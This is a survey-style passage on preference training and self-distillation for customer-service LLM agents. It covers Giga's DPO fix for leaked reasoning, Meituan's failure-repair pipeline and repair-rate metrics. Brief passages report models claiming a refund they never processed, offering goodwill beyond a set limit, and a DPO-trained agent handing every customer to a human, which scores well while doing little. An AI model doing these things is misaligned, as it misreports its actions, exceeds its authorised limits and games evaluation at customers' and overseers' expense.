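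DIMF's scores can't detect a wrong fact in a reply. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, explain that the standard MultiWOZ scores use text in which placeholders replace names, addresses and phone numbers. "The number is [phone]" passes even if the agent would have given an invented number. Better slot extraction should still prevent some errors. In one of DIMF's test conversations, the slot agent had to drop the word "cheap" from an earlier request. An agent that kept it would search too narrowly and might then tell the customer that no other options exist.

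The complaint study could reward hallucinations. Its agents have no tools, so they can't carry out a refund or open an investigation. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still tells a hotel guest, "I've processed a refund of USD 169". Ng and colleagues criticise the reply for showing too little care and explanation, but not for reporting an action that never happened. In another conversation, Qwen3-32B offers $300 in goodwill although its instructions set a limit of $200. Both models also supplied conversations for the SFT data. Unless the team's screening removed such replies, the training may have taught Qwen3-8B to make the same false claims.

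## Giga's text fix: removing one unwanted behaviour with 3,526 pairs

Giga also trained a service agent with DPO and, unlike the three teams above, put the result into live use. Its September 2026 report is a vendor's account of its own product, but it documents targeted preference training in a live service in unusual detail. The training removed a defect other than hallucination. GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model behind some of Giga's agents, wrote its private reasoning into its replies in about 1% of conversations. In a replay of 44,986 turns, the original model leaked its reasoning 111 times and the trained model never did. The trained model also made different decisions on some other turns.

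In one example, a customer asks to speak to a person. The agent writes that this is the customer's first such request and that under the transfer policy it should try to solve the problem itself. It then asks what is wrong with the bill. The customer wasn't meant to read the remarks about the policy, but they may be accurate, so this isn't a hallucination.

### Why prompt changes did not solve it

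GLM-5.2 can reason before it replies or reply directly. Giga turned reasoning off because it delayed replies by one to four seconds on turns that needed a decision. With reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section before the reply, as if the model had already finished thinking. Giga believes that the model still reasons when the rules are dense and the request is vague, and that it does so in the reply because it has nowhere else to do it. On turns prone to this problem, the model leaked reasoning into its reply in 15 of 29 replays with reasoning off and in none of 36 with reasoning on.

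Other models behave similarly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in answers to mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B used them 646 times with reasoning off, while an older model without a reasoning mode never did. Training on a larger share of direct answers made the direct answers shorter, which fits Giga's guess that GLM-5.2 had seen too few of them. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on deliberately difficult questions about images. All of them leaked more often with reasoning off, at rates from 0.3% for GPT-5.5 to 47% for Kimi-K2.6.

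Giga first tried to stop the leaks by changing the agent's instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Leaks before | Leaks after |
|---|---|---|
| Script the reply that offers a transfer | 21% | 0% |
| Script the reply that carries out a transfer | 41% | 0% |
| Remove a one-sentence reminder at the end | 6 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Add the heading "Everything you write goes to the user" | 3 of 96 | 10 of 96 |
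| Add wrong examples copied from real leaks | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| All changes, on a set of 29 test cases | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Scripts worked well, but only where Giga had written one. In one situation, a script cut leaks from all 165 replays to zero, but the model then began to leak in a neighbouring situation. A script specifies what the model should write at one decision point and doesn't change its habit of reasoning aloud elsewhere. The other lessons in the table are less certain, since a change from 6 to 11 leaks in 96 replays could easily be chance.

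Giga also tried filling the empty reasoning section with a fixed sentence stating that the model had already worked out what to do. This stopped habitual leaks, but not leaks on turns that required reasoning. With an unusual voicemail message, the model still leaked in 2 of 30 samples and wrote malformed tool calls in 3. A filter that deleted known phrases missed subtler leaks and did not replace the deleted sentences with correct ones.

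### Building pairs that differ in one respect

Giga rejected supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for two reasons. The model already gave clean replies a high probability, and raising it further would not make the leaky versions less likely. SFT would also teach the tone, length and other features of the example conversations. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) supports the first point, reporting that SFT on correct solutions alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones. But Giga did not train an SFT model for comparison, so its experiment can't show that DPO was necessary.

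The pairs came from synthetic conversations. Giga kept the instructions, the order of turns and the tool calls of real conversations, and replaced the customers' words and personal details with generated ones. It then built the pairs as follows:

1. **Sample replies.** The model answers at each chosen point eight times with reasoning off. At most points it also answers five times with reasoning on.
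2. **Label the leaks.** Text patterns catch leaks with typical wording, and a language-model judge handles the rest. The judge has to quote the leaked words, and Giga discards the label if the quote is not in the reply.
3. **Find the right action.** This is either a particular tool call or a reply without one. If at least 60% of the clean replies take the same action, Giga treats it as correct. Otherwise the majority of the replies written with reasoning on decides.
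4. **Match the action.** The chosen reply is a clean one that takes the correct action. If every sample leaks, Giga draws eight more, and then falls back on a reply written with reasoning on, minus the reasoning.
5. **Add leaks to ordinary replies.** For turns without a leak, Giga places the model's own reasoning in front of a clean reply to create the rejected one.

Giving both replies the same action prevents a serious side effect. If the rejected reply transferred the customer and the chosen one didn't, DPO could teach the model to stop making transfers. In one of Giga's examples, both replies end a call that has reached voicemail. The chosen reply is "I'll end this conversation now." The rejected reply has the same sentence and tool call, but first explains that a function has detected an automated system.

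Giga states that the leak is the only difference in every pair. That is true of the pairs made by adding a leak, which are about 57% of the total. In the others, the leaky and clean replies are separate samples that share an action but may differ in wording. (Giga's counts of the rejected replies add up to 3,488, not 3,526, and it does not explain the other 38.)

The argument for such pairs is that when two replies differ in several ways, DPO gets no information about which difference made one better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) got better results from pairs in which a stronger model had lightly revised a reply than from pairs of separate replies. *StageWell* (2026), a collection of emotional-support dialogues, applies the same principle by having a model rewrite only one quality of a reply at a time. *What Broke &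 Why* (2026) applies it to single steps of a web agent, pairing actions such as setting a priority field to "High" or "Low" on the same page.

The measured benefit of minimal edits can be small. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models for dialogue with autistic children not to endorse a child's mistakes. Asking for minimal edits when creating the pairs raised the share of acceptable replies from 84.1% to 86.8% with plain DPO, or about five more replies out of 182. Four other training methods improved by one to four percentage points.

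Training on minimally edited pairs still had side effects. Plain DPO nearly doubled the average reply length compared with SFT, from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and made the replies more repetitive. DPO had changed the probabilities of words that appeared in both replies in a pair. Giving those words less weight in the rejected reply reduced the average length to 7.8 tokens and raised the share of acceptable replies to 92.3%.

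### The likelihood term and the length correction

Giga changed the DPO loss in two ways. The first change adds the supervised loss on the chosen reply, with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

DPO can make the chosen reply less likely, as happened with DIMF's slot agent, and the extra term counters this. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that can give only three replies, A, B and C. The training data contains one pair, in which A beats B. C is the worst reply but isn't in the data.

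| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| One possible result of DPO | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 100% | 0% | 0% |

DPO's loss is lowest whenever B has zero probability, no matter how the rest is split between A and C. The supervised term trains the model to favour A over C.

In Giga's training, the log-probability of the chosen replies changed by less than 1, while that of the rejected replies fell by about 87. The supervised term should have this effect, but Giga did not report a run without it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that this term can dominate training, because its weight stays fixed while DPO's influence shrinks as the model learns the pairs. The model may then drift from its starting point or overfit. That risk seems modest here, since the chosen replies were almost all the model's own and training went through the pairs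 only once, in 105 steps. The training changed a small set of added weights and cost roughly $500.

The second change corrects for length. In 95% of the pairs the rejected reply is longer, so the model could lower its loss just by learning to write less. Giga used a method from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, which gives less weight to the part of the longer reply that extends beyond the length of the shorter one:

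$$\log \hat{P}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i + \alpha \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th token, *n* is the length of the reply, *m* is the length of the shorter reply in the pair, and α is 0.5 in Giga's training. In the voicemail example, the chosen reply has 5 words and the rejected one has 27, not counting the tool call. If each word were one token, the first 5 words of the rejected reply would count fully and the other 22 would count half, so its effective length would be 16. Since the leak comes first, the clean sentence at the end gets half weight, which should reduce the damage to words that both replies share.

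The method was designed for the opposite case, in which long chosen replies teach a model to be wordy. It shortened answers by 10–40% compared with plain DPO. That result doesn't show that it prevents a model from becoming too brief, and Giga's agent did start to give slightly shorter replies on ordinary turns.

### No leaks in 44,986 turns

Giga first tested the model on leak-prone turns from conversations kept out of training. All types of leak became less common, and most of the remaining leaks were stray English clauses in Spanish conversations. The leak rate also fell for ten invented businesses whose industries and languages did not appear in the training data, so the improvement extended beyond the sets of instructions used in training.

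The largest test used logged requests from five live deployments. Giga had the original model and the trained model each write one new reply to every request. Replaying the original model serves as a control, because the same model can answer the same request differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls a comparison between two samples from one model a null test. Any difference between those samples is noise, and a difference between the original and trained models has to exceed that noise before it can be attributed to training.

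The original model leaked in 111 turns (0.25%) and the trained model in none. The 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the trained model's leak rate at about 0.007% of turns at 95% confidence, though this limit depends on what counts as a trial.

| Sample without leaks | Size | Upper limit of the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| All replayed turns | 44,986 | 0.007% of turns |
| Turns from conversations not in the training set | about 39,600 | 0.008% of turns |
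| Replayed conversations | 4,359 | 0.07% of conversations |
| Live simulations | 1,098 | 0.27% of conversations |

The second row leaves out the 12% of turns that came from conversations represented in training, which hardly changes the limit. The third row is the safer figure because turns from one conversation are not independent, and it is still far below the original 1%. In the simulations, the trained model held whole conversations instead of answering one logged turn at a time. At a rate of 1%, about 11 of those conversations would have contained a leak.

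These limits assume that Giga's labeller finds every leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study finds no events. In Giga's replay, a second judge reviewed only the replies the labeller flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed leaks. The same labeller also selected the leaks for training, so any kind of leak it can't detect would have been left out of both the training and the test count. A random audit of unflagged replies would check for this, as with Giga's voice agent.

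### Changes on other turns

The replay also compared each model's new replies with what the agent had originally said or done.

| Share of the 44,986 turns | Original model, replayed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the production reply | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Same set of tools as the production reply | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Judged substantively worse than the production reply | 4.6% | 5.9% |

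Giga considers a change of one or two points unsurprising, because fine-tuning always alters some of a model's choices. It adds that the judge marked nearly every different action as worse, even for the original model. It concludes that there was "no measurable regression".

Training measurably changed the model's behaviour. The original model differed from its own earlier action on 5.8% of turns, which is the noise level, and the trained model differed on 8.0%. The extra 2.2 points amount to about 990 turns. If turns were independent, chance would explain a difference of only about 0.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that related test questions can make the true margin of error three times as large as one that assumes independence. Tripling the margins gives about 1 point for actions and 0.9 for worse replies, and both changes are larger than that.

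It is less clear whether the change did harm. The production reply is not always right, so a different action may be an improvement, and the table doesn't count replies that were better. If the judge penalises any difference from the production reply, it will mark more replies as worse simply because more of them differ. But if the judge was right about the additional replies it marked as worse, Giga removed 111 leaks and made about 585 replies worse. An unnecessary transfer or a missed tool call can matter more to a customer than a sentence of stray reasoning.

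Giga's other tests are reassuring but could have missed an effect of this size. On held-out ordinary turns, the trained model agreed with the reasoning version of the model as often as the original did. It also did no worse than the original in 639 simulated conversations for one agent and 459 for another. But if about 90% of conversations passed, the larger test would have a margin of error of around 3 points. Scores on two public benchmarks rose by 0.4 points each, but neither benchmark tests customer service. Reviewers could settle the question by taking the turns on which the two models acted differently and judging the right action without knowing which model chose which.

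### Would the method work for hallucinations?

Anyone can cut leaked reasoning out of a reply without knowing a single fact about the business. What remains is usually a complete answer. Cutting an invented refund time out of a reply leaves the customer's question unanswered, a problem that T-Tech probably ran into when it trained on replies edited in this way. The chosen reply therefore needs either the correct fact or an admission that the agent doesn't have it. For a customer who asks how long a refund takes, a team would need at least three kinds of pair:

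| What the evidence contains | Rejected reply | Chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds take ten days | "It'll arrive within five days." | "It'll arrive within ten days." |
| Nothing about refund times | "It'll arrive within five days." | "I don't have a time for that." |
| Refunds take ten days | "I don't have a time for that." | "It'll arrive within ten days." |

The third kind of pair is meant to keep the model from learning to answer "I don't know" whenever a customer asks about refunds. Writing any of these pairs requires checking the evidence first.

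Giga's shortcuts for finding the right action would not work for facts. If all eight samples contain the same invented five-day refund, a majority vote will select it. Turning on reasoning does not reliably fix the problem either. It eliminated the leaks in Giga's replays, but T-Tech's agent still distorted its evidence in some answers when it reasoned first.

A stronger model can correct some errors if the evidence contains the answer. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a reply that had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, but its revision also mentioned the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which was not in the table. A reviser can therefore add one unsupported claim while correcting another, and training would then reward the added claim.

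Errors of fact are also harder to detect than leaks. Wang and colleagues compared judges with human labels in their work on image questions. One judge, Hy3, was right about 98.7% of the leaks it flagged but only 48.8% of the contradictions. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise both faults in an 8-billion-parameter model. Leaks fell from 23.4% to 17.2% of replies, while contradictions rose from 9.7% to 10.9%. The penalty for a contradiction was less than half the penalty for a leak, which may partly explain the difference.

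## Meituan's delivery agent: tracing failures, and a preference-trained model that stopped answering

Repairing a false claim requires working out what information the agent had and what it should have said instead. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese delivery company Meituan does this for a live service agent. The paper also reports three ways of training the agent on these repairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) broke the model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) made it transfer customers to a human straight away. Self-distillation roughly halved the measured failure rate and kept the agent working.

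The agent serves food-delivery customers in Hong Kong, Brazil and five Gulf states. It handles late deliveries, missing items, refunds and cancellations, and can look up orders and pay refunds. At first it ran on GPT-5.4. Meituan wanted a cheaper model of its own, so it fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model, on about 15,000 past conversations. It then updated this model five times, using failures from the model's live conversations. Most of the report's authors work for Meituan, so this is another company's account of its own product.

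### How Meituan confirms a failure

Meituan inspects live conversations around the clock. An outside model, such as GPT, does the judging, so the agent never assesses its own replies. The inspection has five steps:

1. **Freeze.** The system fixes the set of conversations to inspect. It shows the judges the dialogue, tool results, order status and policy, but hides which model wrote the replies and any earlier quality scores.
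2. **Screen.** A model scores how suspicious each conversation looks and notes whether it can point to a specific defect. A low customer rating can raise the score but isn't enough by itself.
3. **Select.** Close analysis is expensive, so only some conversations get it. The system takes the most suspicious ones, some near the screening threshold, and some low-scoring or rare ones that might reveal a new kind of failure.
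4. **Analyse.** A model records what the customer wanted, what the agent did or promised, and which rule it broke. Every conclusion has to link to evidence in the log.
5. **Review.** A separate reviewer challenges this record and labels the conversation bad, expected or inconclusive. A final check requires complete evidence and a single faulty turn. Meituan calls a conversation that passes it a "Bad Case".

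Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show why the review matters. In one, a frustrated customer wanted a refund for a cancelled order. The agent never gave a refund status, and the order card on the screen was from a different restaurant. The tool had returned no order number, and in that case Meituan's policy allows the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order. The reviewer rejected the first analysis of this apparent failure and later accepted a corrected one that labelled the conversation as expected behaviour.

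In the other conversation, the customer named the restaurant, but the agent looked up an older order from a different one. It reported that this order had arrived and had no refund request. After the customer corrected it, the agent showed the same wrong order again. The reviewer confirmed the conversation as a Bad Case.

That second conversation was a service failure without an obvious hallucination. The agent named the restaurant it had checked and described that order accurately. A Bad Case can be an unsupported claim, a policy violation, a wrong tool call, a reply in mixed languages or a lack of empathy, and Jiang and colleagues publish only one rate for all of these. When that rate falls, the agent may be hallucinating less, or it may only be following procedures better.

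### Why the confirmed rate is a lower bound

Meituan divides the number of confirmed Bad Cases by all the conversations in the frozen set:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\text{confirmed Bad Cases}}{\text{all conversations in the set}}$$

The denominator includes inconclusive conversations and those the system never selected for analysis, but neither kind can count as a failure. Suppose 60 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure. If the system selects 45 of those 60 and the reviewer confirms 35, the measured rate is 3.5%, although the true rate is 6%.

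The measured rate is below the true rate only if the inspection misses more failures than it wrongly confirms. That seems likely given the strict evidence rules, but Jiang and colleagues have not yet published a comparison with human labels.

A lower bound can also fall without any improvement in the agent. If the true rate stays at 6%, but inspection finds two thirds of failures before training and only one third afterwards, the measured rate drops from 4% to 2%. This is a real possibility because Fiedler found that a judge's accuracy can vary sharply between models. A random audit of conversations the screener ranked as safe would help rule it out. Meituan's system already selects some of these conversations, but the report doesn't use them to estimate how many failures were missed.

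### Five places where a failure can start

After confirming a failure, Meituan tries to find its cause. In the table below, the causes, the remedies and the first example come from Jiang and colleagues, but the other examples do not.

| Origin | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The tool returns "not picked up", and the agent says the restaurant is still preparing the food | Train the model |
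| **Policy or prompt** | Two rules give different refund limits | Rewrite the rules |
| **Tool or routing** | An order search keeps returning the customer's previous order | Repair the software |
| **Judge** | The reviewer objects to a refund that the policy allows | Correct the judge and discard the label |
| **Infrastructure** | A server fails before the agent can finish | Restore the service and record no quality label |

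Only failures caused by the model lead to training, because training on failures with other causes would teach it bad habits. If an order search often returns the wrong order, an agent trained on those failures might learn to distrust order searches in general, and would keep doing so after engineers fixed the tool. If a refund document gives an outdated limit, the agent could learn the new limit from training and state it despite the document. It would then contradict its evidence, and editing the document would no longer update the rule. Training on a judge's mistake would discourage a correct reply.

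If a tool error comes before the model's first mistake, Meituan doesn't train on the conversation, because the model's later decisions rested on bad information. In the wrong-order conversation above, the software supplied the old order again after the customer had corrected the agent, so the software and the model may both have contributed to the error. Jiang and colleagues don't say how Meituan resolved that case.

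Where possible, Meituan replays a failure while changing one component at a time. If the same model succeeds with a corrected tool, the tool was probably at fault. The system can also label the cause as unknown. However, a model helps make these decisions, and the report doesn't measure how often they are right. It also doesn't give the number of failures from each cause, so readers can't tell what share of the agent's failures training could fix.

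### Repairing the "not picked up" reply

For each failure caused by the model, Meituan cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. GPT-5.6-Sol then writes a replacement for that one decision. It knows how the conversation ended and what the inspection found, but the replacement may rely only on what the agent could see at the time. Jiang and colleagues express this as choosing the smallest acceptable change:

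$$a^{+} \in \arg\min_{a \,\in\, A(x)\, \cap\, M(x)} \delta(a, a^{-})$$

Here *x* is all the information available to the agent, *a*⁻ is the faulty decision, and *a*⁺ is the repaired decision. *A*(*x*) is the set of decisions that the policy allows, *M*(*x*) is the set of decisions whose factual claims are supported by *x*, and δ measures how much the repair changes the decision.

In the example from the report, a status tool had returned only "not picked up". The agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, but the food could equally have been waiting on the counter for a courier. Suppose a record from later in the conversation shows that it was in fact ready. Possible replies would then fare as follows:

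| Reply | Acceptable as a repair? |
|---|---|
| "The restaurant is still preparing your food." | No, this is the original unsupported claim |
| "The courier hasn't picked up your order yet." | Yes, the tool result supports it |
| "Your food is ready and waiting for a courier." | No, although it is true |

The third reply would be a bad training example because the agent would learn to say "ready" whenever it sees "not picked up", even if the food is still cooking. T-Tech's agent faced the same problem when operators gave payment dates that it couldn't see. Knowledge of what happened later can therefore show that a claim should be removed, but it can't supply a replacement fact.

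A repair can also be a tool call. If the agent had a tool that reported the kitchen's progress, the best repair might be to call the tool before replying.

An independent verifier then checks that the model was at fault and that the repair fixes the problem and follows the policy in force on the day of the conversation. Meituan also limits near-duplicates, usually keeping at most two repairs from each repeated handoff scenario. This left 280 repairs for the fifth update.

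### Self-distillation, step by step

SFT and DPO both train on the text of the repair, which DPO pairs with the original mistake. Self-distillation uses the repair only as a hint for a second copy of the model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed this version of the method for mathematics, where the copy with the hint sees a worked solution. Meituan's version works as follows:

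1. The **student**, the model in training, receives the conversation up to the point of the original mistake and writes a new reply.
2. The **teacher** is a frozen copy of the model from before the update. It receives the same conversation, plus the diagnosis, the policy and the verified repair.
3. The teacher doesn't write a reply. It reads the student's reply one token at a time and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next.
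4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The next time the same failure comes up in training, the student writes a fresh reply and the process repeats.

For each position *t* in the student's reply, the loss is:

$$\ell_t = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top 32}} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}\right)$$

Here *q*_t(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *p*_t(*v*) is the student's. The sum covers the 32 tokens with the highest teacher probability.

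Suppose the student has written "Your order" in reply to the customer whose food is late. These invented numbers show the loss for the next word, treating each word as one token:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", leading to "is being prepared" | 80% | 10% | −0.208 |
| "hasn't", leading to "hasn't been picked up" | 10% | 80% | 1.664 |
| Others, with equal probabilities in both models | 10% | 10% | 0 |

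The total is about 1.46, and training reduces it mainly by making "hasn't" more likely. Where the hint makes no difference, the teacher and student start with identical probabilities, so the loss is zero and doesn't push the model to change. SFT instead pushes the model towards every word of the repair, including words unrelated to the mistake.

### The same repairs, three results

Jiang and colleagues started all three methods from the fourth updated model, V4, with the same 280 repairs and the same training budget. They tested the resulting models on 559 simulated conversations. A language model plays the customer, and software tracks the state of each order, so a refund is recorded only if the agent carried it out. To pass, an agent has to take the required steps, leave the order in the right state and avoid forbidden behaviour, which includes reporting an action that never happened. Meituan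 also runs its inspection on these conversations to get the Bad Case rate.

| Model | Simulated cases passed (%) | Bad Case rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V4, before the update | 95.2 | 4.11 |
| SFT | – | – |
| DPO | 15.1 | 1.88 |
| Self-distillation | 94.1 | 1.97 |

The SFT model kept making tool calls without stopping. It failed a trial on a single case, so the team never ran the full test.

The DPO model has a slightly lower Bad Case rate than the self-distilled one, but it is close to useless. It handed customers to a human in its first turn, which left it few chances to make a mistake. At most 15.1% of its conversations both passed the simulation and had no Bad Cases, compared with at least 92% for the self-distilled model. T-Tech saw a milder form of this trade-off when a reward for precision alone produced short, evasive answers.

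The 1.88% rate also doesn't fit a test of 559 cases, where 10 Bad Cases would be 1.79% and 11 would be 1.97%. Several other rates in the report, including GPT-5.4's 4.60%, don't fit either. Some tests may have had fewer usable conversations, which would make small differences between models even harder to interpret.

### Why DPO may have collapsed

Jiang and colleagues blame training on so few fixed texts. A few hundred repairs can show the model what to write in the situations they cover, but they don't preserve its behaviour elsewhere. The same kind of SFT had worked on Meituan's original training set, which was about fifty times larger. In self-distillation, the model's own probabilities preserve most of its behaviour.

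Other research supports the claim about staying close to the original model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on choosing the right tool call. It solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them when it could see a demonstration. Seeing the demonstration also moved its output probabilities only about half as far from the original model's as SFT did (0.68 versus 1.26 on the paper's measure). With self-distillation, the model learned three skills in a row with little loss of earlier ones, while with SFT it lost much of each skill when it moved on to the next.

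This doesn't explain why the DPO agent settled on transfers to a human. As with DIMF's slot agent, DPO may have made the chosen replies less likely, and immediate transfers may have gained the lost probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this effect for a single training update, and Razin and colleagues produced it by training on just one prompt, so 280 pairs are enough to cause it. Alternatively, many of the repairs may themselves have been transfers, since repeated requests for a human were a common source of failures, and DPO may have generalised from them. The probabilities of the chosen replies during training and the share of repairs that were transfers would help to distinguish these explanations, but the report gives neither.

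The comparison is also a weak basis for rejecting DPO in general. Meituan tried four versions of the self-distillation loss but reports only one DPO configuration, without its β or learning rate. That configuration could change all 31 billion of the model's parameters, and its loss had no supervised term to keep the repairs likely. Giga used about 3,500 pairs, trained only a small set of added weights and included a supervised term, and its agent kept working. A fair test would give DPO a supervised term, fewer trainable weights and some ordinary conversations in which the agent should not transfer the customer.

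Jiang and colleagues also left out reward-based training such as GRPO. They argue that the goal is customer satisfaction, and that ratings are too rare, too late and too dependent on things like courier delays to serve as a reward. But T-Tech used GRPO without ratings, rewarding its agent for claims that the evidence supported. Training with a similar reward would have been a useful comparison for repairs of unsupported claims.

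### Does the diagnosis do the teaching?

Meituan's experiment doesn't show how much the diagnosis and repair contributed to the self-distilled model's improvement. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested a similar question in mathematics with a small Qwen model. The model's score rose by 3.1 points when the teacher was given a polished solution, by 1.8 when it was given no solution, and by 1.7 when it was given the answer to a different problem. So more than half of the gain did not depend on having the right solution.

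That result may not carry over to Meituan. In the mathematics experiment, the teacher had its reasoning mode switched on while the student answered directly, so the student could learn from the teacher even when the teacher had no solution. If Meituan's teacher and student ran in the same mode, a teacher without a hint would initially make the same predictions as the student. Meituan could test the value of its diagnoses by giving the teacher a diagnosis from an unrelated failure.

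The hint can also leave traces in the student's replies. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text", even though they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly prevented this. A service agent might similarly apologise for a mistake the customer never saw.

### Five updates

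The table shows the model after its initial fine-tuning (V0) and after each of the five updates. Online satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars, shown as the difference from GPT-5.4, which served other customers during the same period. Jiang and colleagues give *p*-values for three of the six comparisons.

| Version | Simulated cases passed (%) | Bad Case rate (%) | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) | *p*-value |
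|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0 | 6.42 | −4.6 | 0.03 |
| V1 | 93.1 | 4.35 | −8.0 | – |
| V2 | 94.6 | 4.72 | −4.9 | – |
| V3 | 95.3 | 4.47 | −3.1 | – |
| V4 | 95.2 | 4.11 | +0.3 | 0.85 |
| V5 | 94.1 | 1.97 | +1.7 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 4.60 | | |

The initial fine-tuning taught the model Meituan's procedures, raising its pass rate from 79.0% to 93.0%, but it didn't reduce Bad Cases. The Bad Case rate was 5.59% for the untrained Gemma model and 6.42% for V0, a difference of about five conversations that could easily be chance.

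Nearly all of the later improvement came from the first and last updates. Between V1 and V4, the Bad Case rate varied by about three conversations out of 559. Engineers also fixed the software around the model between versions, so the whole trend can't be attributed to training.

V5's rate of 1.97% is 11 Bad Cases out of 559. Its 95% Wilson interval is about 1.1–3.5%, while V0's is about 4.7–8.8%, so the overall fall is too large to attribute to sampling chance. The fall from V4 to V5 is less certain, since V4 had 23 Bad Cases and a standard test of 23 against 11 gives a *p*-value of about 0.04.

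Even that overstates the evidence, because Meituan chose V5 with the same test that produced its score. It compared four versions of the self-distillation loss:

| Version of the loss | Simulated cases passed (%) | Bad Cases out of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 93.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 94.1 | 14 |
| 4 (released as V5) | 94.1 | 11 |

Version 4 won because it had the best average of the two scores. Versions 3 and 4 passed the same share of cases, so the choice came down to a difference of three Bad Cases. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is. If four equally good models each had an expected 13 Bad Cases, the lowest count would typically be about 9 by chance alone. Version 4 also had one undecided case that Meituan didn't count. A fresh set of simulated cases would give a fairer estimate.

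Repeated self-distillation can also make a model worse. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. With a frozen teacher, the model's mathematics score rose to 56% but ended at 34%, and its tool-use score fell to 10%, compared with 49% for the original model. With a teacher that changed a little at every step, the model collapsed after the third subject. A model trained with GRPO ended above the original in every area. Refreshing the teacher occasionally and freezing it in between worked better than changing it at every step. Meituan's design is similar, with a new frozen teacher for each update. Meituan's updates also all concern the same job, so they should interfere with each other less. The agent's pass rate fell from 95.3% to 94.1% over the last two updates, but that is a difference of only about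 seven conversations.

### What satisfied customers can't show

V0 did significantly worse with customers than GPT-5.4. V4 and V5 did about as well as GPT-5.4, which Jiang and colleagues describe as parity. But ratings are sparse, and the 95% interval for V5, inferred from the *p*-value, runs from roughly 3 points below GPT-5.4 to 6 points above it, so V5 could still be slightly worse. Completely replacing GPT-5.4 with V5 cuts the cost of serving an order by 70.5%.

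Satisfaction also didn't track the Bad Case rate closely. The first update cut Bad Cases by about a third, but the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points, perhaps partly because customers and their problems differed between periods. Like repeat contact in T-Tech's trials, ratings are a poor guide to hallucinations, because customers usually rate a conversation before finding out whether what the agent said was true.

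## Repair rates reported by category: what they show and what they hide

Unlike Meituan's single Bad Case rate, a repair rate can cover one kind of error at a time. For a category *k*, it is:

$$R_k = \frac{\text{failed cases in } k \text{ that are now acceptable}}{\text{failed cases in } k \text{ that the team retested}}$$

If an agent invented a refund time in 50 logged conversations and its new version handles 40 of them acceptably, the repair rate is 80%. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the 40 would have gone well without any change, or what happened to conversations that were fine before.

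A repair rate also depends on which failures are counted, because teams rarely retest all of them. Meituan gives each case one of four outcomes: admitted to training, routed elsewhere because the model wasn't at fault, rejected by the verifier, or pending. Jiang and colleagues do not treat the excluded cases as failures the model can't learn from, which is reasonable for training, but anyone reporting a repair rate should still state how many cases were excluded. Suppose a company confirms 1,000 failures, retests the 300 it blames on the model and repairs 240. It has repaired 80% of the retested cases but only 24% of the confirmed failures.

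### UXBench Pro: old failures, new assistants

The clearest published example of repair rates by category comes from general-purpose assistants. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with 71,221 sessions in which users of a Chinese assistant had given explicit negative feedback. They removed duplicates and garbled requests, and had a language model rewrite the queries to protect privacy. AI critics then debated whether each failure was genuine and rejected 32.7% of the sessions, so many complaints did not point to a clear fault in the reply. The team balanced the sample across 12 kinds of task and had people review it, which left 1,000 cases.

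Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote new replies to these requests without tools and with reasoning turned off. A reward model trained on users' preferences between replies evaluated the new replies.

| Original failure | New replies judged satisfactory (%) |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 54.8 |
| Misread intent | 53.1 |
| Verbosity | 32.8 |
| Formatting | 32.4 |
| All failures | 42.9 |

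Stronger assistants repaired more failures in every category, but long-windedness remained hard for all of them. Developers can use these results to decide what to work on next. The overall repair rate would not have shown this pattern. It also barely reflects how well assistants repair factual errors, which make up only 6.8% of the benchmark. Repairing every factual error would have raised the overall rate only from 42.9% to 46.0%.

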